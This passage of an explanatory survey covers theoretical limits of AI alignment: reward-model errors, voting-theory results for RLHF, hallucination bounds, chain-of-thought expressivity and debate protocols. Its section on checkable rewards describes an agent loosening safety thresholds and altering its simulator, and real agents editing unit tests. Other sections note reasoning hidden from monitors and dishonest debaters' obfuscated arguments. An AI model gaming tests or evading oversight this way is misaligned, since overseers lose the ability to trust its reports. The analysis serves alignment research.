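Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In the example with 1.84 nats, one proxy with an independent error gives a true gain of 1.35σ at the optimum. Averaging four such proxies raises the gain to 1.71σ, against a limit of 1.92σ. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the errors average to zero for every output, the result of training against the average of n bounded rewards approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n.

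Reward models trained on the same data by the same method may well share mistakes. If half of the error variance in the example were common to all the proxies, the true gain could not exceed 1.56σ, however many proxies were used. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem leaves out such systematic bias. They also cite experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

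Methods that allow for reward errors help most when the proxy is mediocre. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such methods. When the proxy agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs, they all performed about equally well. The main comparison used a proxy with 85.7% agreement, which left more error to correct.

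Fresh feedback deals with shared mistakes more directly, because people can label the outputs that the current model produces. Gao and colleagues estimate from their curve that splitting training into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds β · d · ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test the estimate's assumption that α and β stay the same in every round.

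Later work supports the idea of diminishing returns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on new feedback slows over-optimisation but helps less with each round. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates corrected a proxy that had learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, but training over-optimised the corrected proxy within 200 steps in every round. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was significantly more robust.

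### Checkable rewards

Scoring outputs with a program avoids the errors of a learned reward, and a pass-or-fail score rules out heavy tails. But the program's test can still differ from what people want. Marklund and colleagues describe a hypothetical coding agent that manages an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety checks. The agent loosens the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then modifies the simulator so that its code still passes. They compare this with reports of real agents that changed unit tests to improve their scores.

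According to the formula for the optimum, training on a pass-or-fail reward multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so the ratio of honest passes to cheats stays as it was in the base model. Suppose the base model solves a problem honestly 10% of the time and passes by tampering 0.1% of the time. A trained model that always passes would then cheat about 1% of the time. If the base model instead solved a harder problem honestly once in a billion attempts and cheated once in a thousand, nearly every pass would be a cheat. Real training may change the ratio in either direction, since it doesn't reach this optimum exactly. A test that detects tampering would reduce cheating, as would a base model that finds honest solutions more often, but adding more problems of the same difficulty would not.

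## Combining preferences that conflict

Calling a proxy reward inaccurate assumes that there is a single true reward to compare it with. When people want different things, developers first have to decide how to combine their preferences. Since the 1950s, voting theorists have proved that no method of combining preferences has every property one might want, and several papers extend such results to RLHF.

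### One score per output

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each output y a score r(y), and assumes that people prefer y to another output z with probability

exp( r(y) ) / ( exp( r(y) ) + exp( r(z) ) )

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. This is a sensible way to estimate one person's tastes from noisy judgements. When the comparisons come from many people, the scores describe what *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices at once.

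### A cycle among three answers

Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C from best to worst. The first ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this pattern a Condorcet cycle. No set of scores can match all three majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

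Equal scores leave the answers' relative probabilities as they were in the base model. The scores don't represent the majority preferences, but that isn't obviously a bad result. Each answer is one person's first choice, another's second and another's third, so the rankings don't show that any answer is best overall.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, if there are no ties, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. The argument above shows that a cycle rules out such scores. If there is no cycle, some answer beats all the rest, because otherwise every answer would lose to another, and moving repeatedly from an answer to one that beats it would eventually lead back to an earlier answer, completing a cycle. We can therefore construct the scores by giving the winner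 the highest score, removing it, and repeating with the remaining answers.

In a simulation, about 6% of the ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three answers produced a cycle. With more answers, cycles become almost certain under the assumptions of Liu and colleagues. If three people rank answers at random, any three answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. We can split 300 answers into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that no group forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

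Liu and colleagues extend this result to the Luce model, in which each answer has a weight. A person picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from the rest in the same way, and so on. The probability that a person prefers y to z is then y's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so a reward model fits the population perfectly. Cycles still appear because a fixed number of people rank an ever larger number of answers, and their majorities differ by chance from the population's. The theorem therefore shows that a small panel will produce cycles even if the population has none. Real disagreement can also cause cycles, and Liu and colleagues cite an example from real data, but their theorem does not estimate how often this happens.

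### A game instead of a score

Liu and colleagues also study Nash learning from human feedback, a method that needs no scores. Two models answer the same prompt, and each is trained to give the answer that more people prefer. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy. In the three-person cycle, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Any single answer would lose to another by two to one, but the even mixture wins half the time against each answer.

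Without ties, the equilibrium is a single answer exactly when that answer beats every other by a majority. Such winners become rare as the number of answers n grows. With three people and the Luce model, the probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n. Liu and colleagues conclude that Nash learning can preserve minority preferences where RLHF would collapse to a single answer. But if there are only two answers and 51% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium always gives the first. The comparison assumes a KL penalty close to zero, and a larger penalty would keep some variety under either method.

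### Conditions that no rule satisfies

A reward model can rank answers differently from the majority even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two people prefer A to B to C, and three prefer C to A to B. C beats each of the others by three to two. But A wins seven of its ten comparisons and C wins only six, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first. If everyone compares every pair, the fit always ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) identifies this with the Borda ranking, an old voting rule. RLHF with a weak penalty would favour A, and Nash learning would favour C. Either choice is defensible, since a majority prefers C to each alternative, but two people rank C last and nobody ranks A last.

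Without B, C beats A three to two and the fit puts C first, so the order of A and C depends on whether the data include B. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 impossibility theorem shows that some flaw of this kind is unavoidable. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while satisfying three conditions: the group prefers x to y if everyone does, the group's order of x and y depends only on how individuals order those two, and no single person dictates the result.

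Standard reward learning can even violate the first condition. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Ge and colleagues, considers rewards that are a weighted sum of fixed features. It proves that a reward fitted by minimising any of a broad class of losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, will sometimes rank one option above another that everyone prefers. The fitted reward will also sometimes fail to give a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when one exists.

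A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the features are detail and warmth, everyone likes warmth, and some people dislike detail. In one pair of answers, the first has one more unit of detail, and 60% prefer it. In another pair, the first has five more units of detail and one more of warmth, and 75% prefer it. The weights that fit both percentages are 0.41 for detail and −0.93 for warmth. The weight for warmth is negative because five units of detail alone would predict 88% support, and the extra unit of warmth has to lower that to 75%. Suppose a third pair differs only by a thousandth of a unit of warmth. Everyone prefers the warmer answer, but the difference is too small to affect the weights much, so the reward model still scores the colder one higher. The proof by Ge and colleagues also uses two options with a vanishingly small difference, as *A Survey of Reinforcement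 Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

If the model can give any score to any output, the Bradley–Terry fit never contradicts a unanimous preference. Neural reward models fall between this case and a linear model with fixed features, because their last layer computes a weighted sum of features but training also changes the features. Developers can reduce the problem even when the features are fixed. Ge and colleagues adapt a voting rule that satisfies their conditions, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that violates those conditions less often than the Bradley–Terry fit does.

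### The cost of not knowing how much people care

The previous theorems show only that a condition fails, whereas Gölz and colleagues measure how much worse off people are. They define an alignment method's distortion as the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over populations. Each person's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, and people compare answers according to their own Bradley–Terry models. A number s sets how sharply their choices respond to differences in utility.

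Let s be 5, and suppose 32% of people have utility 1 for answer A and 0 for every other answer. The remaining 68% have utility 0 for A and 0.2 for every other answer. A person in the first group picks A over another answer 99.3% of the time, and a person in the second group picks the other answer 73% of the time. Every pair of answers therefore splits the votes evenly, and no amount of data can reveal that A is special. Yet A's average utility is 0.32, compared with 0.14 for each of the others. The votes don't reflect this difference because, although the first group cares five times as much, its votes are only about twice as lopsided.

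By making the second group's utility smaller and adjusting the sizes of the groups, Gölz and colleagues obtain a lower bound for every method that sees one comparison per person:

distortion ≥ (s/2) · (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

They also prove that Nash learning achieves this bound, so the last column of the table is a guarantee as well as a limit.

| s | Chance of choosing utility 1 over utility 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Share of the best average utility that Nash learning guarantees |
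|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 92% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 20% |

Distortion is worse when people choose more consistently, because someone who nearly always picks the better answer reveals little about how much better it is.

RLHF does worse than Nash learning. Without a limit on KL divergence, its distortion is at least about s when s is large, and never more than about s²/4. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in s. In the example that proves this, people mostly compare answers A and B with a third answer that the base model almost never writes. The reward model fits those comparisons at the expense of ranking A and B correctly, but the limit on divergence means the tuned model must almost always write A or B. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be when people compare answers that come from the base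 model.

The lower bound depends on how developers collect feedback. If they could obtain many comparisons from each person and knew which came from whom, they could estimate individual utilities and the distortion would disappear. When each person gives two or more comparisons, the bound no longer applies to every method, but it still applies to RLHF and Nash learning.

### Alignment as agreement

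Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, makes a broader claim about conflicting values. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents have different information and different initial beliefs, and they exchange messages. They succeed if, for each objective, every pair of agents ends with estimates of its expected value that differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi states that for some objectives and beliefs, any way of communicating takes at least on the order of

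M · N² · log(1/ε) bits

even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives a proof in which each agent holds a private random number. The objective is the sum of these numbers, scaled so that each contributes up to 1/2. If one agent sends another t bits about its number, the probability that their estimates agree is at most 2ε · 2ᵗ. Agreement therefore takes at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)) bits, or about 5.6 bits for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Each objective uses new numbers, so the bits add up over the M objectives. The proof then adds them up over all pairs of agents, which gives the factor of N².

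This last step is a mistake, because one message can serve many pairs. For 1,000 agents, adding up the bits for every pair gives about 2.8 million bits per objective. But if each agent broadcasts its number, rounded to 16 bits, everyone can work out the sum accurately enough with only 16,000 bits in total. The sum also breaks the framework's rule that objectives lie between 0 and 1, since it can reach 500. If it is rescaled to fit, no agent's number can change it by more than 0.001, so all 1,000 agents agree to within 0.01 before anyone sends a message. Some other objective might still require N² bits. The argument does work for two agents, where the number of bits grows in proportion to M.

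Even taken at face value, the bound is modest. With 100 objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, it is about 83 megabytes, ignoring constants. It becomes exponentially large only if the number of objectives or agents does, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective.

Nayebi also shows how the agents can reach agreement. They take turns reporting their current estimates. As long as they disagree, some report will eventually surprise a listener, who can then rule out some states. After enough of these steps, the agents can construct a shared set of initial beliefs and then use an earlier protocol by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson to bring their estimates together. The whole procedure takes at most on the order of M·N²·D + M³·N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states.

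The general lower bound doesn't include D, but Nayebi proves one that does for protocols that construct shared beliefs in this way and in which no single bit is too informative. For those protocols, the upper and lower bounds roughly match when D is large. If two agents instead share initial beliefs from the start, they need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are.

Nayebi calculates that two agents with limited computing power might need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits to agree on one objective, even with loose tolerances. But this is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it doesn't show that the task is that hard. A separate lower bound, for protocols that rely on sampling, grows exponentially with the number of states, D. Its proof uses beliefs that differ by only about e⁻ᴰ, so the agents have to sample an extremely rare event. With 100 states,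 that event would turn up less than once in 10⁴³ samples. Nayebi infers that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces, but the proof doesn't show that training pushes a model towards the events that sampling misses.

### Is this a limit on alignment itself?

Nayebi describes the results as "rigorous limits to alignment itself, not merely to particular methods". They do cover every method if alignment means that all agents must reach nearly the same estimate for every objective. But a model can be safe without such agreement. For example, two people with opposite political views can use the same assistant, and it can refuse to help either of them make a weapon without settling their dispute. Agreement doesn't guarantee safety either, because a model could predict people's judgements accurately and still act against them.

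Nayebi argues that real agents can only do worse than ideal ones. That is reasonable for a given set of objectives, but the theorem also assumes objectives chosen to be hard. In the proof, agreement on one objective doesn't help predict agreement on the next. Human values are more closely related, so knowing someone's views on ten questions often helps predict their view on the eleventh. Nayebi sensibly treats the bound as a reason to choose objectives carefully, and recommends aligning systems with a small set that people can agree on and concentrating on the situations most important for safety.

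### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim that no RLHF system can be representative of diverse values, robust and computationally tractable at the same time. They say they prove that a system with the first two properties needs a number of operations proportional to 2ᵈ, where d is the number of dimensions of the context. However, the paper states the trilemma only informally and does not derive this bound. The full formula also has n in the denominator, and elsewhere n stands for the size of the population. If n has the same meaning here, serving more people would take fewer operations, which is the opposite of what they argue.

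The exponential term does not follow from Sahoo and colleagues' definitions. They call a policy representative if its estimated average value is within ε of its true average over the population. If values lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality shows that a random sample of about 18,000 people is enough to estimate the average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whether the population is a million or eight billion. They call a policy robust if its average value stays above a minimum with probability at least 1 − δ over random disturbances. For δ = 0.001, about 3,000 random tests without a failure would show this with similar confidence. Asking 18,000 people about each test would take about 55 million judgements. That would be expensive, but it is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰ possible contexts they mention.

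These figures are for checking a finished policy, and finding a good one may take more data. Even so, the exponential appears only when Sahoo and colleagues replace the random disturbances with the worst possible ones and multiply the number of disturbances by the number of people. A context with d yes-or-no features has 2ᵈ possible combinations, and someone who learns nothing about one combination from any other has to examine them all, which learning methods are designed to avoid. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their "complexity sketches" rely on worst-case reasoning that may overstate the resources needed, and suggest testing a hundred or so realistic scenarios instead.

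### Fair rules and safe models

Arrow's theorem and related theorems show that no rule satisfies every fairness condition for every possible set of preferences, but they do not rule out an acceptably safe model. For example, the three people whose preferences form a cycle might all rank last a fourth answer, D, which contains dangerous instructions. No reward model can represent the majority preferences among A, B and C, but scores of 0 for those three and −10 for D correctly separate the acceptable answers from the dangerous one. With a KL penalty weight of 1, these scores make D about 22,000 times rarer relative to the others.

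Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two answers tie, answers can be sorted into groups so that a majority prefers every answer in a higher group to every answer in a lower one, and cycles occur only within groups. If majorities prefer each safe answer to each unsafe one, no cycle can contain both kinds. Fairness does not guarantee safety, because a rule that respects unanimous preferences will choose a flattering falsehood over the truth if everyone prefers it.

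The theorems matter more when people disagree about what is safe. Some people may want a model to give exact drug doses to anyone who asks, while others consider this reckless. Comparison data alone cannot determine which answer the model should give, because Bradley–Terry and Nash learning can select different answers from the same data. The developer has to choose a rule, and can't truthfully describe the result as simply what people prefer. Letting users choose their own settings avoids the problem for answers that affect only them, but not for answers that put other people at risk.

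The distortion bound implies that collecting more single comparisons from new people may never reveal that a minority would suffer badly from an answer the majority only mildly prefers. To find this out, developers would need to ask the same people several questions, or ask how much the outcome matters to them.

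## Limit arguments that were answered by changing an assumption

Developers can avoid the distortion bound by asking the same people several questions, which changes one of its assumptions. Other well-known limit arguments also became much weaker when developers or theorists changed an assumption. The mathematics was sound, and in each case part of the limit still holds.

### Compounding errors

The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in talks in 2023 that language models cannot stay reliable over long texts, because they write one token at a time and errors accumulate. If each token is wrong with independent probability e, a text of n tokens is entirely right with probability

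(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 10,000, this is about 0.00005, or one text in 22,000. A model that makes a tenth as many errors would get 37% of such texts right, but its success rate would fall back to 0.00005 on texts ten times as long.

Models in 2026 do far better than this. They often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more and can involve many thousands of tokens. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous software engineering and new mathematical research among the tasks that developers now train models to do.

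The formula assumes that errors are independent, but they may come in clusters. For example, the average error rate per token can be 0.001 while 99% of texts have no errors, if the other 1% have 10% of their tokens wrong.

A more important assumption is that a wrong token can never be corrected. This holds for a task like the exact 200-token sequence, but people usually judge a finished program or a final answer, and the model can reread its work, run tests and fix faults. Suppose that at each token, correct work acquires a fault with probability 0.001, and the model repairs faulty work with probability 0.05. The probability that the work is free of faults then levels off at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or about 98%, however long the text gets.

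Self-correction only helps with errors that the model detects. Suppose it writes 10,000 tokens in 100 segments, tests each segment, and rewrites any that fail. If the error probability per token is e = 0.001, the first draft of a segment is right 90% of the time. If the test catches every error and each rewrite is a fresh attempt, the model ends up with a correct text after writing about 11% more. If the test misses 1% of faulty segments, the whole text is right 90% of the time. For a text a hundred times as long, that probability falls to about 0.00003. The original argument therefore still applies to undetected errors, though these occur at a much lower rate. Rewriting also fails if the model makes the same mistake every time.

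Some errors cannot be repaired even when the model notices them immediately. If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance at each step of deleting data that nobody can recover, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100,000 steps. The compounding formula is a reasonable guide for such actions, and better self-correction does not change that.

### What one pass can compute

Another argument concerns the structure of transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer works on all positions at once, so a longer input gets more parallel computation but no more consecutive steps. Theorists compare transformers with TC⁰ circuits, which have a fixed number of layers, a size that grows only as a power of the input length, and gates that can do things like take a majority vote over any number of inputs. According to *On the Expressive Power of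 Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer in a single pass inside TC⁰.

Finding the final order of five cups after a long list of rearrangements means combining all the rearrangements. Theorists widely conjecture that no TC⁰ circuit can do this for lists of every length. If they are right, no transformer of fixed size can do it in one pass either.

Even then, the limit concerns lists that can grow without bound. A network can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one rearrangement remains. This takes 20 rounds for a million instructions, and a model with several dozen layers may have enough layers to do it. The conjecture therefore doesn't show that a particular model must fail on lists that fit in its context window.

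Researchers got around the limit by letting the model write down intermediate results, known as a chain of thought. After each instruction, the model writes the current order of the cups. One pass can then easily work out the next order from the current one and the next instruction. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that, with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth and precision can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can, provided its internal vectors grow with the logarithm of the input length.

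The number of chain-of-thought steps determines how much computational power a transformer gains. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, prove that a logarithmic number of steps, about ten for an input of 1,000 tokens, adds little. Under standard conjectures, such a transformer still cannot always determine whether a network of one-way links contains a route between two points. As *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) notes in describing their work, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P if the number of steps can grow as a power of the input length. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows in the same way.

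With unlimited steps, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine by using the tokens it writes as the machine's memory. Some questions about its behavior then become undecidable, as they are for arbitrary programs, unless developers cap the output length.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. A model may also need more steps than its developers are willing to pay for, and theorists have proved lower bounds on the number of steps that several natural problems require.

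In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims that a network's width and number of layers set a maximum reasoning depth, beyond which accuracy collapses whatever the training. The measured maximum ranged from 19 to 31 across twelve architectures, and fine-tuning on reasoning of the ideal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. These measurements may reveal a real weakness in how the models reason. But a ceiling on all chains of thought would conflict with the theorems above, so the proof must depend on some restriction that those theorems do not have. Guo also reports that systems with access to tools outperform reasoning models on a software benchmark at about a third of the cost, so developers can raise performance without changing the network's depth.

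A model can also add steps without writing tokens. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes looped transformers, which do this by running their internal activations through the same layers repeatedly. With the same number of iterations, they can perform every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can. This matters for supervision because an ordinary transformer that needs more consecutive steps than it has layers must pass some intermediate results through its written tokens. A monitor has a chance of reading those results there, though the tokens may not mean what they appear to mean. A looped transformer can take the extra steps internally, so the monitor loses that chance.

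### Facts that appear only once

Language models sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) prove a lower bound on how often this happens under certain conditions. They consider arbitrary facts that no rule could predict, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training data contain no errors and that the model generates statements without a prompt.

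Their bound uses an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on work by Alan Turing. Let M be the share of the n facts in the training data, counting repetitions, that appear exactly once. If someone removes one of the n at random, M is the probability that the remaining data do not contain it. M is therefore a good estimate of the probability that the next fact in new text is missing from the training data.

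A model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it generates with a given probability are about that common in real text. A calibrated model has to give unseen statements a total probability of about M. But it can't tell which of them are true, and nearly all the possibilities are false, so most of that probability goes to falsehoods. With 99% probability over the choice of training data,

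hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

The theorem also assumes that unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true. If M is 20%, the miscalibration is 2%, there are a million falsehoods for every fact, and n is a million, the bound is about 17%. Kalai and Vempala also show that a nearly calibrated model need not hallucinate at a rate much above M, so M is close to the best possible lower bound in this setting.

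This argument does not imply that models must hallucinate about arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala point out that most article titles probably appear many times, so models that invent references must do so for some other reason. They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because post-training can reduce it by making the model less calibrated. They include OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was less well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after reinforcement learning.

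Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli made the broader claim in their 2024 paper *Hallucination is Inevitable*, using an argument that resembles Turing's proof about the halting problem. They list every possible model and every possible prompt, then define the correct answer to the nth prompt as something other than the nth model's answer. Every model is therefore wrong about at least one prompt. However, the correct answers were chosen to make the models fail, and any other answer is defined as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Proving that a model gives at least one wrong answer also doesn't establish how often it misleads users.

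### Permission to say "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the statistical argument and show how models can escape it. They start from the task of telling valid statements from errors. The test is an even mixture of valid statements and randomly chosen errors. To use a language model as the classifier, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements,

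model's error rate ≥ 2 · (classifier's error rate) − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

For example, suppose 20% of birthday statements concern people whose birthdays are missing from the training data. Then about 20% of the test concerns these people, and the classifier can do no better than chance on them. Even if it makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 10%. Since each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, the model's own error rate is at least 0.2 − 1/364 − δ, or about 19.7% minus δ.

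A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound because the model puts all its probability on a sentence that is rare in ordinary text, so δ is close to 1. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, but post-training doesn't have to. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful system that looks up answers in a database, does calculations with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

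Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after post-training largely because of how developers grade models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing therefore raises the expected score, even if the chance of being right is 1 in 365. They propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's probability of being right is above t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right then loses 0.6 points on average, while one with a 90% chance gains 0.6.

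In trials from May 2025, the open model DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. Three popular models all gave a wrong title and year for Kalai's dissertation. These examples show that the problem persisted after post-training, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded models for abstaining. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.3, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering whenever it has more than a 30% chance of being right. Raising the abstention reward to 0.9 prevents more errors, but also makes the model withhold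 many answers that would have been correct.

A model that abstains still lacks the missing facts, and it has to identify which facts those are, which is harder than always refusing. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence suggesting that models' internal activations contain useful information about whether their answers are correct. They also cite theorems showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Developers can therefore reduce falsehoods by accepting a model that produces a narrower range of outputs, but the theorems don't measure how much less useful that model would be.

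### Arguments that nobody can refute

A model's supervisors may be unable to check its work, even if the model knows whether the work is correct. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. One system breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The researchers proved that a judge with limited time could use such debates to settle any problem solvable with an amount of memory that grows as a power of the problem's size. But their proof assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power.

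In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report a serious problem that this assumption hid. They tested the method with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They call these obfuscated arguments.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number with no known factors. A fast test proves that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has no prime factors below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would need to factor the number to know which. If the dishonest debater keeps dividing the range into smaller parts, almost every part that anyone checks will contain no factor.

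Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and found no reliable way for a judge to tell them from honest arguments that were also long and complicated. They concluded that people can trust an argument only when a random search would find any flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to make it fail.

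### Probabilities instead of refutations

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes what the second debater has to do. A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and Alice earns a reward only if she was right about the direction of Bob's error.

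Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice can only guess, so she will usually choose a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his estimate will be off by about 0.01. Her reward depends on how far off his estimate is, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw from both of them.

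But Bob could use the same low probabilities to defeat a correct argument that depends on every subclaim. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε.

For example, suppose a drug counts as effective if most published studies support it, and two-thirds do. At least a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong to reverse the conclusion. This argument has ρ = 4. If a conclusion needs all 99 of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 99.

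Brown-Cohen and colleagues originally defined stability in a way that made their main theorem wrong. They corrected the definition in a July 2026 revision. The new theorem applies to an equilibrium in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it. If Alice's arguments are stable and she can answer every subclaim, with few enough exceptions, her original answers are correct on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions.

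"Few enough" means that each condition fails on at most an ε/ρ^(d+1) share of questions, where d is the number of rounds. With ρ = 4, five rounds and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees correct answers on more than 95% of questions, provided each condition fails on at most about 2.4 questions in a million. The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. For q = 10, this factor is about a billion. The proof builds Bob with a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that developers can train one.

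### The price of instability

Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol that works for the same class of problems. Alice states which subclaims are true, and Bob checks whether her argument is too sensitive to errors. If it is, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument.

In the drug example, suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the studies support the drug, but most do not. She must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies, so if Bob picks one at random from those she calls supportive, he finds a false claim at least a quarter of the time. Over five rounds, he has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can recognise. Repeating the debate about 3,100 times raises this to 95%. An exhaustive search with 99 subclaims at each of five levels would require about 9.5 billion checks.

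This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the guarantee for prover–estimator debate holds only on average over questions. Honest play is also the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other does. Bob never needs to know where the mistake is, so obfuscation doesn't help Alice.

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound for protocols that use human judgement only by asking questions. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the final questions are all different, any such protocol with d rounds needs at least (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d human judgements to be right with probability 1 − ε. With ρ = 4, five rounds and an error rate of 5%, this is about 920 judgements. With the same number of rounds and error rate, an argument in which all 99 subclaims must be true at every level needs about 8.6 billion. Obfuscation therefore remains a serious problem for fragile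 arguments.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes protocols in which a single untrusted system, with no second debater, convinces a judge who checks only a small sample of human judgements. These protocols therefore don't assume that two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is truthful. The main protocols require a stable answer, meaning one that stays the same when a small share of the judgements change. The paper cites a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showing that no protocol of this kind can work for all computations, because an unstable answer may depend on every judgement.

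Many useful arguments are fragile. For example, one false step can ruin a mathematical proof, although Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a proof checker for mathematical subclaims. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems, points out that most practical computations contain at least one unstable step. If a debater misinterprets the question at the start, any amount of later evidence may support the wrong conclusion.

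### A guarantee for most cases

The theorem about prover–estimator debate is what UK AISI calls an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a system will meet a specification if developers give the process enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. Applying the theorem to a real model requires several further arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau et al., 2025) sets these out for an AI system that does research inside an AI company.

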